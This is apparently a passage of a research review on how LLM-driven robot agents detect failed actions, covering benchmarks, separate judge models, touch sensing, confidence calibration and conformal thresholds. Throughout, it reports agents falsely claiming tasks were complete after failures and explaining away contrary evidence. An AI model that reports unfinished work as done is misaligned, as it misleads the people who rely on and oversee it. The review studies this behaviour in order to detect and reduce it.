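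It is less clear whether stronger models also judge their failures better. Astra did in CodeActionBench, where it overclaimed on 18% of the failed attempts that ended in a claim, compared with 48% for Opus 5. In *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests learning from demonstrations, Astra declared the task done in 24% of its failed robot runs, Qwen3.8-Max in 26% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 45%. In nearly all the other failed runs, the agent gave up.

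Astra's good record after failures may owe more to how OpenAI trained it than to its skill with a robot. Qwen3.8-Max is a much weaker robot controller, completing only 11 of its 75 attempts in CodeActionBench, yet in ICLWorld it reported its failures almost as often as Astra did. Claude Opus 5.5, a strong general model, was more likely to report an unfinished task as complete. In VIGIL, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the most goals of the ten models but reported success in 53% of the episodes it failed, a higher rate than GPT-5.4's.

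## Why do planners keep a wrong belief when the camera contradicts it?

Most robot agents now receive new camera images after every movement, but they often keep beliefs that those images contradict. For example, an agent that has concluded a can is in the drawer may still believe this after the next image shows the can on the counter. This happens for at least four reasons.

| Cause | Example | Would another image from the same camera help? |
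|---|---|---|
| **The agent doesn't look again** | The can rolls out of the drawer after the agent has ticked off that step | Yes |
| **The images don't show the fault** | The can has fallen behind the drawer, out of view | No |
| **The agent misreads the images** | The can is on the counter in plain view, but the agent's reasoning places it in the drawer | Sometimes |
| **The agent explains the fault away** | The can keeps the drawer from closing fully, and the agent's reasoning blames a stiff runner | Rarely |

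### Failures visible in the agent's own images

Bai and colleagues compared agents' completion claims with the real outcomes of 390 simulated episodes per agent. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes (96 of 117). Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9% (78 of 110).

The researchers then tested whether the agents' own images showed these failures. They gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the instruction, a hint and the last images the agent received before its claim. This judge correctly classified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also correctly classified 95.4% and 98.7% of their true claims, respectively, so it was not answering "failure" most of the time.

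In one episode, Codex had to stand dominoes in a chain that would topple towards a bell. In its closing message, Codex mentioned that a blue domino had fallen over but still claimed the task was complete. The judge, given the same images, answered that the fallen domino broke the chain.

The judge's results cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed. The share of visible failures would probably be lower over all 30 tasks.

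Codex and the judge both ran on GPT-6 Astra, so the model's inability to interpret the images can't explain why Codex missed failures that the judge recognised. The judge differed from Codex in having no record of the episode and a single direct question to answer. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot system whose monitor has similarly limited context. The monitor receives images from before, during and after an action, but not the command, so it can't infer the result from what the robot was supposed to do. The judge experiment doesn't show how much withholding the history matters, though. Codex might have recognised just as many failures with its full history if asked the same direct question.

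### Reporting failed actions barely helped

If agents overlook failures in their images, an explicit report of each failed action might help. Bai and colleagues tested this by running their rule-based checks after every grasp and placement. They ran Claude Code for 60 episodes in each of three settings. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Setting | Failed episodes | Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim |
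|---|---|---|
| No checks | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| The agent receives reports of failed actions | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Reports plus automatic retries | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The percentage falls from row to row, but the number of false claims hardly changes. The rate was lower with retries only because more episodes failed. The retries also rarely worked, with only 2 of 32 corrections recovering a failed grasp.

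One reason is that every action can succeed while the task fails. A robot can grasp a domino properly and set it down upright, but too far from the next one for the chain to fall. Checks on the grasp and the placement would both correctly return "success". Some of the reports were probably wrong too, especially those on placements. Sixty episodes per setting are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

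### When agents don't look again

For most of the false claims that the judge recognised, the agent had not requested another observation (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). This was less careless than it sounds, because the system automatically returned new images after every arm movement, and the judge needed only those images to recognise the false claims. In these cases, another look from the same cameras would mostly have repeated evidence the agent already had.

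Rechecking a completed step matters more when a later action undoes it. *LEAF* tracked this on 13 simulated tasks. In some of them, closing a lid could knock blocks off their marks. Later actions undid a completed step in 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts and about half of GPT-6 Astra's. Agents restored everything they had undone in at most a third of such attempts. Once an agent had marked a step in its plan as done, it seldom checked that step again.

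Planners can also look less often when they write programs that run several actions between replies. In one of Bai and colleagues' trials on a real robot, Claude Code placed dominoes with a program that didn't check their spacing, then wrongly declared the task complete after five replies. When it issued one action at a time on the same layout, it took 27 replies and the whole chain fell.

Agents may also settle on an answer before they have seen the relevant evidence. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) hid information that a simulated kitchen robot needed, such as the location of an object or a mark on the underside of a mug. To finish, the agent had to press a button, which fixed its score. The best frontier agent succeeded in only 24% of episodes, and agents often decided too early. The strongest could carry out most of the required actions when given the hidden information,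 so carrying out actions was not the main difficulty. But the agent's context held only the two most recent sets of images, so some agents may have lost evidence they had already seen.

### When the images are unclear or misread

Some faults are too small to see. When Bai and colleagues' agents folded a T-shirt, a 2 cm misalignment covered only about eight pixels in the robot's head camera.

In other cases, the image is clear but fits several explanations. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes an object slipping out of a robot's gripper on the way to its destination. The next image showed an empty gripper, as it would have if the robot had placed the object correctly or never picked it up. Vision-language models with no memory of earlier steps consistently treated the slip as a successful placement and moved on. A view of the destination would have shown whether the placement had succeeded, and a record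 of where the arm was when the object disappeared might have too.

A misleading text report can make the image harder to interpret. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), language-model agents navigated simulated buildings, and the movement tool reported each step as executed even if a wall had blocked it. The only sign of a blocked step was an unchanged view. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 was stuck at a doorway with the same view from step 87 to step 191, while the tool reported every forward step as executed. The agent stopped 8.9 metres from its goal.

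The same fault affected a real four-legged robot in that study. The agent commanded a turn of about 90 degrees and the robot turned only about 11, but the tool confirmed the full turn. The agent then followed the wrong heading until a person stopped the run. The agent got the wrong belief from the tool and failed to use the camera to correct it.

### The transparent lid

*LEAF* was built to study failures that an agent can't fix by simply trying again. It has 40 simulated tasks for a single arm, each in three versions, which gives 120 instances. Every task contains a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach:

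- a constant error in where the gripper goes
- an action that disturbs other objects or interrupts the task
- a grasp or movement that can't work
- a misleading shape, such as a transparent obstacle
- a hidden physical property, such as an off-centre weight

Six longer tasks combine several traps. After each command, the agent receives two images and the arm's position, but it learns whether it succeeded only when the attempt ends. It has up to three attempts.

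GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 50.0% and 47.5% of instances on the first attempt, but only 20% of the instances with misleading shapes. Two of the misleading-shape tasks produce failures that are hard to see. In one, a clear lid covers a box, so cubes released above the box land on the lid. In the other, clear end caps make a phone too long for the box it seems to fit.

Agents claimed success on 85% of their failed attempts at these two tasks. In 69% of the false claims by Astra and Opus, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away as normal. The agent had inspected the scene after its last release in only 14% of the false claims. The 69% comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may not show what determined their decisions.

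Three runs by Opus on the same version of the lid task show how this happens. The robot had to put two red cubes into a red box and two blue cubes into a blue box with a lid.

1. **First attempt.** The agent located the cubes by their colour, which is no help in detecting clear plastic. It released them over the boxes and claimed success. The red cubes were in their box, but both blue cubes were on the lid.
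2. **Retry without the cause.** A new agent received the record of the first attempt and learned only that it had failed. It lowered a blue cube towards a height of 45 mm, but the gripper stopped at 61.4 mm. The agent's reasoning blamed the front wall of the box. It moved the cube inwards and tried again, and the gripper stopped at 61.4 mm again. The agent let go, looked from above and concluded that the cube was on the floor of the box. It spent its remaining budget on small sideways adjustments and never touched the lid.
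3. **Retry with the cause.** The researchers told another new agent that cubes released over the blue box would stop on a lid at the height of the rim, but not how to remove it. The agent lowered its closed, empty gripper over the box, and it stopped at 61.4 mm. The agent then pushed the lid off from the side, put the blue cubes in the box and completed the task in 35 movement commands.

In the second run, the agent already had good evidence against its explanation that the cube had caught on the front wall. The cube should have gone lower once it was clear of the wall, but it stopped at the same height each time, as it would if a flat surface covered the whole opening. The third agent got the same reading and used it to confirm that there was a lid.

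In the main experiment, four models made a total of 36 attempts and never removed the lid. Prompting Opus to verify every condition of the goal raised its success rate on these subtle failures from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause raised the rate to 88%. These percentages match one and seven successes in eight attempts, so they may rest on very few runs. A cube on a clear lid looks much like a cube inside the box, so an agent that checks from above is likely to repeat its mistake. Instructions to check the scene first didn't prevent false claims in *RoboARCade* either.

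Opus could carry out the movements once the researchers told it about the lid, as the 88% result shows. Because they had supplied that fact, the result doesn't test whether Opus could have worked out the cause alone.

### Seeing a failure without finding its cause

Agents also repeat mistakes when the failure is obvious. In another *LEAF* task, a thin card has a hidden weight at one end and tips off its shelf if the robot slides that end out first. After failing this way, Astra and Opus slid out the weighted end again in 10 of 11 retries. The agents succeeded in all nine runs in which the researchers told them about the weight.

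In 51% of the attempts where the two models missed a hidden cause, they attributed the problem to an imprecise movement and changed the speed, force or distance. In another 33%, they treated the anomaly as a normal part of the scene.

The researchers also varied how much a new agent learned about an earlier failure. They used eight tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physical properties and restarted each model from its own failed first attempts.

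| What the new agent learned | Claude Opus 5.5 recovered | GPT-6 Astra recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% |
| Also the measured error, such as an object's distance from its target | 53% | 50% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% |

The measured error came from the simulator, so it was more exact than any estimate the agent could make from an image. It helped Astra considerably and Opus a little, but each model still failed about half the time. So better perception of the outcome would solve only part of the problem on these tasks.

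An agent may express doubt and still not act on it. In the navigation study, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 18 of 100 episodes in one run, and it admitted in 15 closing messages that it couldn't confirm its arrival. In one, it wrote that it "never actually saw a bathroom", which was what it was meant to find. The correct alternative had been in view in 14 of the failed episodes, but the agent turned back in only three, each time too late. A language model made this analysis, and no person checked it independently.

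### Poor perception, unused evidence or no test?

When a failure is visible in the final images, the best-supported explanation is that agents don't use the evidence they have. The model that made Codex's false claims recognised about four-fifths of them when it judged them in a fresh context. Poor perception still matters, since the judge missed the other fifth, and three in ten of Claude Code's false claims, even though the tasks were chosen because their outcomes could be seen.

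In *RoboARCade*, Sharma and colleagues seem to give perception an even smaller role. Only 2% to 6% of attempted subtasks failed because the agent didn't understand the scene, and most other failures came from a poor choice of method or an imprecise movement. But the scene-understanding category covers only whether the agent understood what to do. A beam left a millimetre out of place counted as a failure of precision, even if the agent couldn't see the gap. The categories also don't cover why the agent claimed success after a movement failed. An agent can understand a scene well enough to choose the right beam and still misjudge whether the beam is in place.

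When agents did misunderstand the scene, they rarely recovered. After an attempt with the wrong object, no agent ever completed the subtask on the next try, although each agent made only 5 to 14 such retries. Agents could also keep choosing wrong methods. On retries after a wrong method, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a wrong one again 76% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-6 Astra using the same interface.

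Much of the apparent disagreement between the benchmarks comes from their tasks. Bai and colleagues' judge worked only on tasks with visible outcomes, so the most likely finding was planners not using the evidence they had. *LEAF* uses traps that a static image rarely reveals, so its agents fail mainly because they don't test their assumptions. *RoboARCade* includes assembly with very tight tolerances, which produces many precision errors, and *RoboQuest* deliberately hides information, which penalises agents that stop searching early. None of these results shows how common each cause would be in an ordinary kitchen.

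The causes can also combine. On the lid task, the images were ambiguous, the agent misread them, and its explanation for the stalled gripper left it no reason to investigate. Lowering an empty gripper, which took one command, revealed the lid, and a clearer camera might have done so too.

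## Which cross-checks between feedback sources catch errors?

A second check helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. A judge that isn't given the planner's reasoning can correct a planner that misreads an image as showing the expected result, but a blocked camera causes errors in both. A touch sensor doesn't depend on the camera, although it also misses some errors. The most direct evidence is for separate judges, and it comes from a replay of only 20 failed steps.

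### What a second detector can add

Suppose two success detectors each accept 20% of failed steps and reject 5% of successful ones, and the robot treats a step as successful only if both report success. If their errors are independent, the pair accepts 4% of failed steps (20% × 20%) and rejects 9.75% of successful ones (100% − 95% × 95%).

| Rule for reporting success | How the errors overlap | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
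|---|---|---|---|
| One detector decides | – | 20% | 5% |
| Both must report success | Independent | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both must report success | Identical | 20% | 5% |
| Both must report success | Both accept the same failures, but reject successes independently | 20% | 9.75% |
| Either one is enough | Independent | 36% | 0.25% |

If the two detectors always make the same errors, the second one adds work but catches no more errors. If they accept the same failures but reject different successes, the pair is worse than one detector. This could happen when a blocked view hides the same failures from both, while each rejects a few successes for unrelated reasons.

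Even with independent errors, the pair isn't always worthwhile. Over 1,000 attempts at a skill that succeeds 90% of the time, the pair cuts false successes from 20 to 4 but raises false failures from 45 to about 88. This helps only if a false success does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a false failure. If the skill succeeds half the time, the pair removes 80 false successes and adds about 24 false failures, so it helps unless a false failure does more than 3.4 times as much harm as a false success.

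The papers on the main designs below don't report how often two checks were wrong about the same step, so we have to use what the checks share to judge how much their errors overlap.

### Two questions about the same images

In an early example, the kitchen robot in *Inner Monologue* used two models to check whether a skill had succeeded. A "foresight" model received an image from before the skill, one from after it and the skill's name, such as "pick up the coke can", and output the probability of success. A "hindsight" model, added to reduce false successes, received the same images but not the skill's name, and estimated which of the robot's skills best matched the change between them. The robot reported success only if the foresight probability was above a threshold and the hindsight model's top choice was the commanded skill.

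This cross-check can catch a wrong action that looks like success. If the robot is meant to pick up the can but picks up the apple beside it, the foresight model may accept the step because a grasp clearly took place, while the hindsight model selects "pick up the apple". But both models use the same two images and build on the same image model, CLIP. If the can stands behind the gripper and appears to be inside it, both will probably be wrong.

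If the foresight model wrongly rejects a step, the hindsight model can't correct the error, because it runs only after the foresight model accepts a step. The hindsight model may also report false failures of its own, for example by confusing two similar cans. The study reports how many tasks the robot completed, but not how often the two models together were wrong.

The tabletop robot in the same study had two feedback sources with even more in common, because both relied on the detector MDETR. One source was MDETR's list of objects. The other was a success detector, which compared the moved object's position, as estimated by MDETR, with the intended position. Because MDETR's boxes were often off-centre, the success detector accepted stacking errors of up to 3 cm, even though the blocks were only 4 cm wide. The arm also aimed at the centres of these boxes, so one misplaced box could cause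 both a failed grasp and an error in checking it. The robot still did far better with both sources than with either alone, which shows that feedback sources can complement each other without being independent.

Another approach is to ask one model several times. In *EVO-WAM* (2026), a vision-language model checks generated images of a robot's task. It first describes them without knowing the task, which should keep the instruction from biasing the description. It then receives the instruction and checks the goal, the release of the gripper, and whether the objects and the robot look consistent. Two further assessments have to confirm the result. If errors were independent, three assessments with the error rates above would together accept only 0.8% of failures and reject 14% of successes. But repetition mainly removes random variation in a model's answers, so all three assessments will miss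 a fault that the images don't show.

### A judge that doesn't see the planner's reasoning

FEIJOA checks some outcomes with sensors and others with a separate model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, acting as a judge. Gripper readings give evidence that the robot is holding something, and the robot's measured position shows where a drive ended. For skills such as placing and wiping, the judge receives a claim about the intended effect and images from before and after, but not the planner's history. It returns a verdict with a reason and sometimes a suggested correction.

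Agarwal and colleagues replayed 20 placing and wiping steps that had failed in their trials on the Spot robot. They restored the planner's context up to each failure and let it choose the next action under three conditions. If the planner asked for another look, it received the image taken after the step and one more turn.

| Evidence given to the planner | Failed steps it marked as done |
|---|---|
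| Status text | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Status text and before-and-after images | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Status text, images and the judge's verdict | 2 of 20 (10%) |

With only the status text, the planner often requested an image and then usually detected the failure. When it received the images automatically, it still missed almost a third of the failures. Agarwal and colleagues credit the judge's direct question and limited context, but neither the replay nor the fresh-judge experiment by Bai and colleagues separates the effects of the two.

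The sample is small, and adding the verdict to the images changed the result by only four steps. Even if the verdict corrected those four and made none worse, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. The fall from nine to two is harder to attribute to chance.

More importantly, the researchers found the 20 failures by checking the judge's failure verdicts by hand, which left out any failure that the judge had accepted as a success. The 10% therefore measures how often the planner disregarded a correct verdict, not how often the judge misses a failure.

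If the judge passes 20% of failures as successes and the planner always accepts a verdict of success, the planner would miss that 20% plus 10% of the other 80%, or 28% of all failures. Its 30% miss rate with images alone would probably rise too, because the failures that the judge misses are likely to be harder to see. The replay also contained no successful steps, so it can't be used to measure the false alarm rate.

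The judge checks whether each skill had its intended effect. Like the action checks Bai and colleagues tested, it can't detect that the planner chose the wrong skill or left one out.

*ProactiveVLA* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) isolates its verifier in a similar way but sets stricter rules for evidence. Its simulated robot practises on tasks it sets itself, such as opening a drawer, and stores what it learns for later. The verifier receives the practice task, the planner's claim that the task is complete, the results of the relevant actions, and images from before and after. The verifier may pass a task only if the images show a clear change for every part of the task.

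Neither a tool's report of success nor visible contact is enough to show that an action succeeded. If the robot touched a stove knob but no image shows the knob or the stove changing, the planner must judge the result "failed" or "uncertain". It is instructed to move to an unobstructed viewpoint and wait for the image to settle before judging.

These rules should catch a tool's report of a movement that never happened. They can't confirm a change that leaves no visible trace, such as a latch clicking shut. The verifier is also not fully isolated from the planner, because it reads the planner's claim and the planner chooses which actions and observations to cite as evidence.

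Tian and colleagues used the verifier only for practice tasks, and used the simulator to check whether the robot had completed its assigned tasks. They measured the effect of removing three other parts of the system but not the verifier, so its contribution is unknown.

### Measured positions and an "uncertain" flag

*Cybo-Waiter* (Ren, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that checks its steps mainly by geometry. For each step, the planner writes success conditions in advance, such as "the table supports the cup". Software then finds the objects in colour and depth images, estimates their positions and sizes, and tests the conditions. A condition counts as met only after it has held for a set number of consecutive frames, such as ten.

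Requiring a condition to appear met in ten consecutive frames filters out brief errors. If 20% of frames wrongly showed the condition as met, and the errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million sequences. But if the software steadily mistakes a bowl for the cup, ten frames are no better than one. The rule can also delay a correct report. If 5% of frames wrongly show a met condition as unmet, only about 60% of ten-frame sequences will be free of errors.

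The geometric check takes priority as long as its measurements are reliable. When they are not, the system raises an "uncertain" flag and can consult a vision-language model. If the geometric check and the model disagree, the robot looks again or repeats its object localization before it reports success. However, the model uses images from the same camera and may also receive the object outlines and measurements, so it could repeat an error in them.

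A success condition can also be wrong even if the robot measures it perfectly. In the paper's example plan, the robot has to put a cup in a container, but the success condition requires only that a table supports the cup for ten frames. A cup that never left the table would meet it. The example is a short illustration and may not match the conditions used on the robot, but it omits part of the instruction, like the flawed simulator rules.

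On three long tasks, the robot succeeded in 24 of 30 trials with this supervision and 18 of 30 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the supervision also removed the diagnoses that triggered replanning, so the test doesn't show how much the comparison of geometry with a second model contributed.

The verifier in *FIT-MAC* (2026) checks whether the gripper has closed, whether the object moves with it, and whether the object stays in place after release. The second check catches an empty gripper, which can close without lifting the object. The verifier first looks for signs that the robot is tracking the wrong object, since a successful grasp of the wrong object would pass all the other checks.

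### Touch and vision

Touch and vision are the feedback sources most likely to fail independently of each other, because problems such as poor lighting or a worn pressure pad affect only one of them.

Vision is least reliable at the moment of contact. In *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a robot hand that used only vision grasped its target in 14 of 25 real trials. It succeeded in four of five trials in each of the two best scene conditions, but in only one of five in the worst. It often detected a bad grasp only when the lift failed, and then repeated the same cycle. In one demonstration, a version with contact feedback took over after such a failure, rejected the poor contact, grasped again and lifted the object.

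*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compared the two senses more directly. On three tasks that depend on contact, a robot succeeded more often with touch sensors and no wrist camera than with a wrist camera and no touch sensors. The difference was statistically significant on two of the tasks. The robot kept its other cameras in both setups. The study used one robot, one type of touch sensor and one training run.

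These experiments measure how well a robot performs a task, so they are only indirect evidence about success detection. They suggest that touch provides information a camera lacks, but they don't show how often a touch-based detector and a visual one would both classify the same failed attempt as a success.

Touch sensing can also miss errors. In a failed trial from *RT²C* (2026), a robot hand pressed a container's latch with the middle segment of a finger, but only the fingertip had touch sensors. The robot got no tactile evidence that the latch was still open, and it withdrew its hands. A camera with a clear view of the latch might have shown that it was open.

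In a crowded drawer, the objects around a can may hide it from the camera and also press against the robot's fingertips, so the image and the pressure reading could both wrongly suggest that the robot has grasped it.

Adding a similar sensor may not help. In the simulated peg task of *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, joint readings missed about a third of the false successes, and adding force readings made no measurable difference.

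### Rules that make an agent check its own work

A robot without touch sensors can still learn something from contact, because its joints show where the arm stopped. LEAF-Lite, a set of written instructions from *LEAF*, tells an agent to use this. It adds no sensor and no second model. Its five rules are:

- Before an action that is hard to undo, test the assumption behind it with a small, reversible movement, such as slowly lowering the closed gripper.
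- Look again after every release, and check each condition of the goal before finishing.
- After completing a subgoal, recheck all the earlier ones and restore any that have come undone.
- After a failed attempt, write down the facts and change at least one named choice, such as the grasp point, instead of only the speed or force.
- If a movement stops short or the gripper closes on nothing, treat this as a sign of a wrong belief and test it.

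The researchers compared LEAF-Lite with three other harnesses, which add planning or memory around the model. All ran GPT-6.1 Sol on the same 120 task instances.

| Added harness | False completion claims | Undone subgoals restored | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 25% | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| LEAF-Lite | 14% | 60% | 52.5% | 90.0% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 22% | 25% | 45.8% | 75.8% |
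| EmbodiedEvo | 28% | 50% | 49.2% | 79.2% |
| RPent | 28% | 33% | 48.3% | 84.2% |

After a failed attempt, RPent starts a new session with a written summary and requires the agent to change a named choice. This improved success within three attempts by nine points, but false completion claims rose from 22% to 28%. Both can rise because the agent is shown after each attempt whether it succeeded, so a harness can help it use that result without helping it detect failures by itself.

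LEAF-Lite was the only one that lowered the rate of false claims, but the evidence is weak. The comparison gives 14% and 22% without counts, and those percentages would match 5 and 8 false claims out of 36. The researchers wrote the five rules after studying failures on these 40 tasks, so although the rules name no task or object, they may work less well on tasks with other kinds of traps. The agent received all five rules together, so the result doesn't show which ones helped.

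The rules should catch different errors. Rechecking finished subgoals catches visible changes that the agent would otherwise miss. A physical probe can detect things the camera can't, such as the transparent lid, but it takes time, can disturb the scene, and works only if the agent interprets the result correctly.

### When the checks disagree

*Inner Monologue* treats any disagreement between its two detectors as a failure. FEIJOA gives the planner all the evidence and lets it decide, so the planner was able to mark two steps as done against the judge's verdict. In *CoTacWAM* (2026), a separate detector that uses touch and joint readings must confirm a failure before the robot corrects it. Requiring two detectors to agree on a failure helps prevent false alarms but misses more real failures, as the 36% in the first table shows.

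When two detectors disagree, the better default depends on how reliable the skill is. If a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the two independent detectors from the start of this section disagree on about 118 of 1,000 attempts. About 86 of those, or 73%, are successes, so treating every disagreement as a failure would usually be wrong. If the skill succeeds half the time, 77% of the disagreements are failures.

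When two detectors disagree, consulting a third can work better than always accepting or always rejecting the step. If the third has the same error rates as the first two and all errors are independent, the robot accepts 10.4% of failures and rejects 0.7% of successes. Both rates are lower than a single detector's, and with the reliable skill the robot needs the third check on only about 12% of steps. The advantage depends on getting new evidence, for example by moving the camera or testing the grasp with a small lift, instead of reading the same image again.

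Some feedback sources only seem to disagree because they measure different things. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks separately whether the arm moved as requested, whether the observed response fits what the robot knows about its own body, and whether the intended effect appeared. Reports of a completed movement and a failed grasp can therefore both be correct. If something blocks the view of the result, the system records the effect as unknown instead of absent, so a can that is hidden from view doesn't count as evidence of a failed grasp.

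## What should a planner do when a report may be wrong?

A planner that reads `Pick up the can. Success: no` can retry or move on, but it can also look again, move the camera, test the grasp by touch, ask a person, or choose steps that work whether or not the can is in the gripper.

| Option | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the report | Reports are reliable, or mistakes are easy to undo | Later steps build on any error |
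| Look again from the same place | The error is brief, such as a blurred frame | A blocked view stays blocked |
| Move to a better view | Something hides the object | It takes time, and some results leave no visible trace |
| Test by touch | The surface is hidden or transparent | The test can disturb the scene |
| Ask a person | The robot can't check for itself | It interrupts someone, who may also be wrong |
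| Choose a plan that works either way | The possible situations share a workable plan | It adds steps, and there may be no such plan |

### Working out one decision

The constructed detector described earlier recognises 95% of successes and 80% of failures. If it reports a failure on a skill that succeeds 90% of the time, there is still a 36% chance that the step succeeded. Retrying is the better choice if a needless retry does less than about 1.8 times (64% ÷ 36%) as much harm as moving on from a real failure. That is probably true of picking up a can, but may not be of dispensing medicine.

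A second, independent report of failure makes the decision much easier. Out of 1,000 attempts, the detector would twice reject about 2 of the 900 successes (900 × 5% × 5%) and 64 of the 100 failures (100 × 80% × 80%). The chance that the step succeeded falls to 3.4%, so the planner should retry unless a needless retry is at least 28 times as harmful as moving on after a failure.

After a report of success, the chance of a hidden failure is only 2.3%. A second look that catches 80% of failures would find one in about 1.8% of cases, so it is worth up to 1.8% of the harm an undetected failure would cause. If that failure would waste ten minutes, the look is worth up to 11 seconds, ignoring new false alarms. Those would occur in another 4.9% of cases, and if each one wastes a minute, the look is worth only 8 seconds. For a skill that works half the time, a second look after a report of success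 is worth up to 14% of the harm an undetected failure would cause, again ignoring false alarms.

All of this assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that the second look sometimes repeats the first result because the same thing blocks the view, and is otherwise independent.

| How often the second look just repeats the first verdict | Chance the step had succeeded after two failure reports | Value of a second look after a success report, as a share of the harm avoided |
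|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Half the time | 25% | 0.9% |
| 90% of the time | 34% | 0.2% |
| Always | 36% | 0% |

Even at 50%, the second failure report loses most of its benefit. A planner that treats such reports as independent would calculate a 3.4% chance of being wrong when the real chance was 25%.

### Asking for help when the detector is unsure

These calculations require measured error rates for each skill. A confidence threshold uses the detector's own uncertainty instead. The robot accepts reports whose confidence is above the threshold and asks a person about the rest.

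Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, tested this early on with a system called KnowLoop. They compared three measures of a vision-language model's confidence:

- **Token probability** is the probability the model assigns to the word it outputs, such as "yes".
- **Entropy** measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at 50% and about 0.29 at 95%.
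- **Self-stated confidence** is a percentage that the model writes in its answer.

They also compared three prompts. The first asked directly whether the image matched the expected result, and the second, also direct, had the model describe the spatial relations between objects first. The third was indirect and asked the model to pick the next step from the plan, without mentioning success. The step just taken counted as successful if the model picked the one that should follow it.

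The test set had 142 images, 72 of successes and 70 of failures, from five tasks: placing a mouse on a notebook, placing a sponge in a drawer, placing a smartphone on a drawer, opening a drawer and closing a drawer. The researchers used LLaVA, an open model, as the detector because GPT-4V's token probabilities were unavailable. The last three columns give the average accuracy as the researchers removed more of the least confident answers.

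| Prompt | Accuracy on all images | Token probability | Entropy | Self-stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, compare with expected result | 57.5% | 65% | 65% | 44% |
| Direct, describe spatial relations first | 66.0% | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| Indirect, choose the next step | 29.2% | 49% | 44% | 4% |

LLaVA was a poor detector compared with always answering "success", which would have been right 51% of the time. Token probability and entropy helped to identify its mistakes, though only slightly with the spatial prompt. The two measures gave the same results on the direct prompts because, with two possible answers, they rank verdicts in the same order. LLaVA's stated confidence did not help, and the model failed to give a usable figure in 31% to 54% of cases.

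Zheng and colleagues then used entropy and the first prompt on a real robot arm. Without feedback, the arm completed 70% to 80% of tasks when undisturbed, but none when a person moved objects or got in the way. The table compares KnowLoop, which used LLaVA but asked a person whenever the uncertainty exceeded 0.6, with detectors that the robot always trusted.

| Task | Success, GPT-4V | Success, LLaVA | Success, KnowLoop | Checks passed to a person |
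|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the sponge on the notebook | 10% | 30% | 70% | 28% |
| Put the smartphone in the drawer | 20% | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| Open the drawer | 40% | 10% | 70% | 22% |

KnowLoop was right on 76% to 81% of the checks it did not pass to a person, compared with 26% to 58% for LLaVA without the filter. False reports of failure were a serious problem in this system because any report of failure sent the robot back to the first step of the plan.

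A person had to answer roughly one check in four, which is a lot for a household robot. The study did not compare the robot with one that asked equally often but at random, so some of the gain may have come just from having a person answer a quarter of the checks. All the success rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per task.

### Is the confidence calibrated?

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence should be correct. KnowLoop only required that less confident verdicts be wrong more often. A planner that weighs the harm of each mistake, as in the worked decision, needs calibrated confidence because it uses those numbers as probabilities.

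Recent models' confidence estimates are still often wrong. *VISOR* (2026) used Gemini and GPT models to judge robot performance on four tasks. The models missed slight collisions and brief losses of control, and they were often highly confident even when they were wrong. Confidence can also be too low, as RoboJev's estimates on unfamiliar recordings showed.

Zollo and Zemel (2025) found in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the models that move the arm also give miscalibrated estimates of their own chance of success. The paper proposes two corrections that need little computation. The first combines the model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction. The second, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts raw confidence into a probability, with a separate curve for each part of the action.

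*VLAConf* (2026) scores how closely a run resembles successful demonstrations, then converts that score into a probability of success using a small set of runs with known outcomes, which someone must label correctly.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If a skill succeeds 90% of the time, a detector that reports 90% confidence in success after every attempt is perfectly calibrated but never identifies a failure.

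### Thresholds that bound the error rate

Conformal prediction sets a threshold on held-out data so that the rate of a chosen kind of error stays at or below a chosen level. Suppose a detector computes failure scores throughout each run. The designer collects 99 successful runs, records the highest score in each, and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. A new successful run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm.

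*SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold changes during a run. Setting the threshold requires only successful runs, which makes the method practical for a robot whose failures are rare or hard to collect. But the bound covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

*SAFE* describes an alarm at the 5% level as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" of 95%, which could be misread as meaning that 95% of alarms are correct. The constructed detector also raises false alarms on 5% of successes, but 36% of its alarms are wrong.

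The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its threshold in a similar way and warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors, changed surroundings or a different operator can invalidate the bound. A robot calibrated in a laboratory and then moved to a kitchen would need new calibration runs there.

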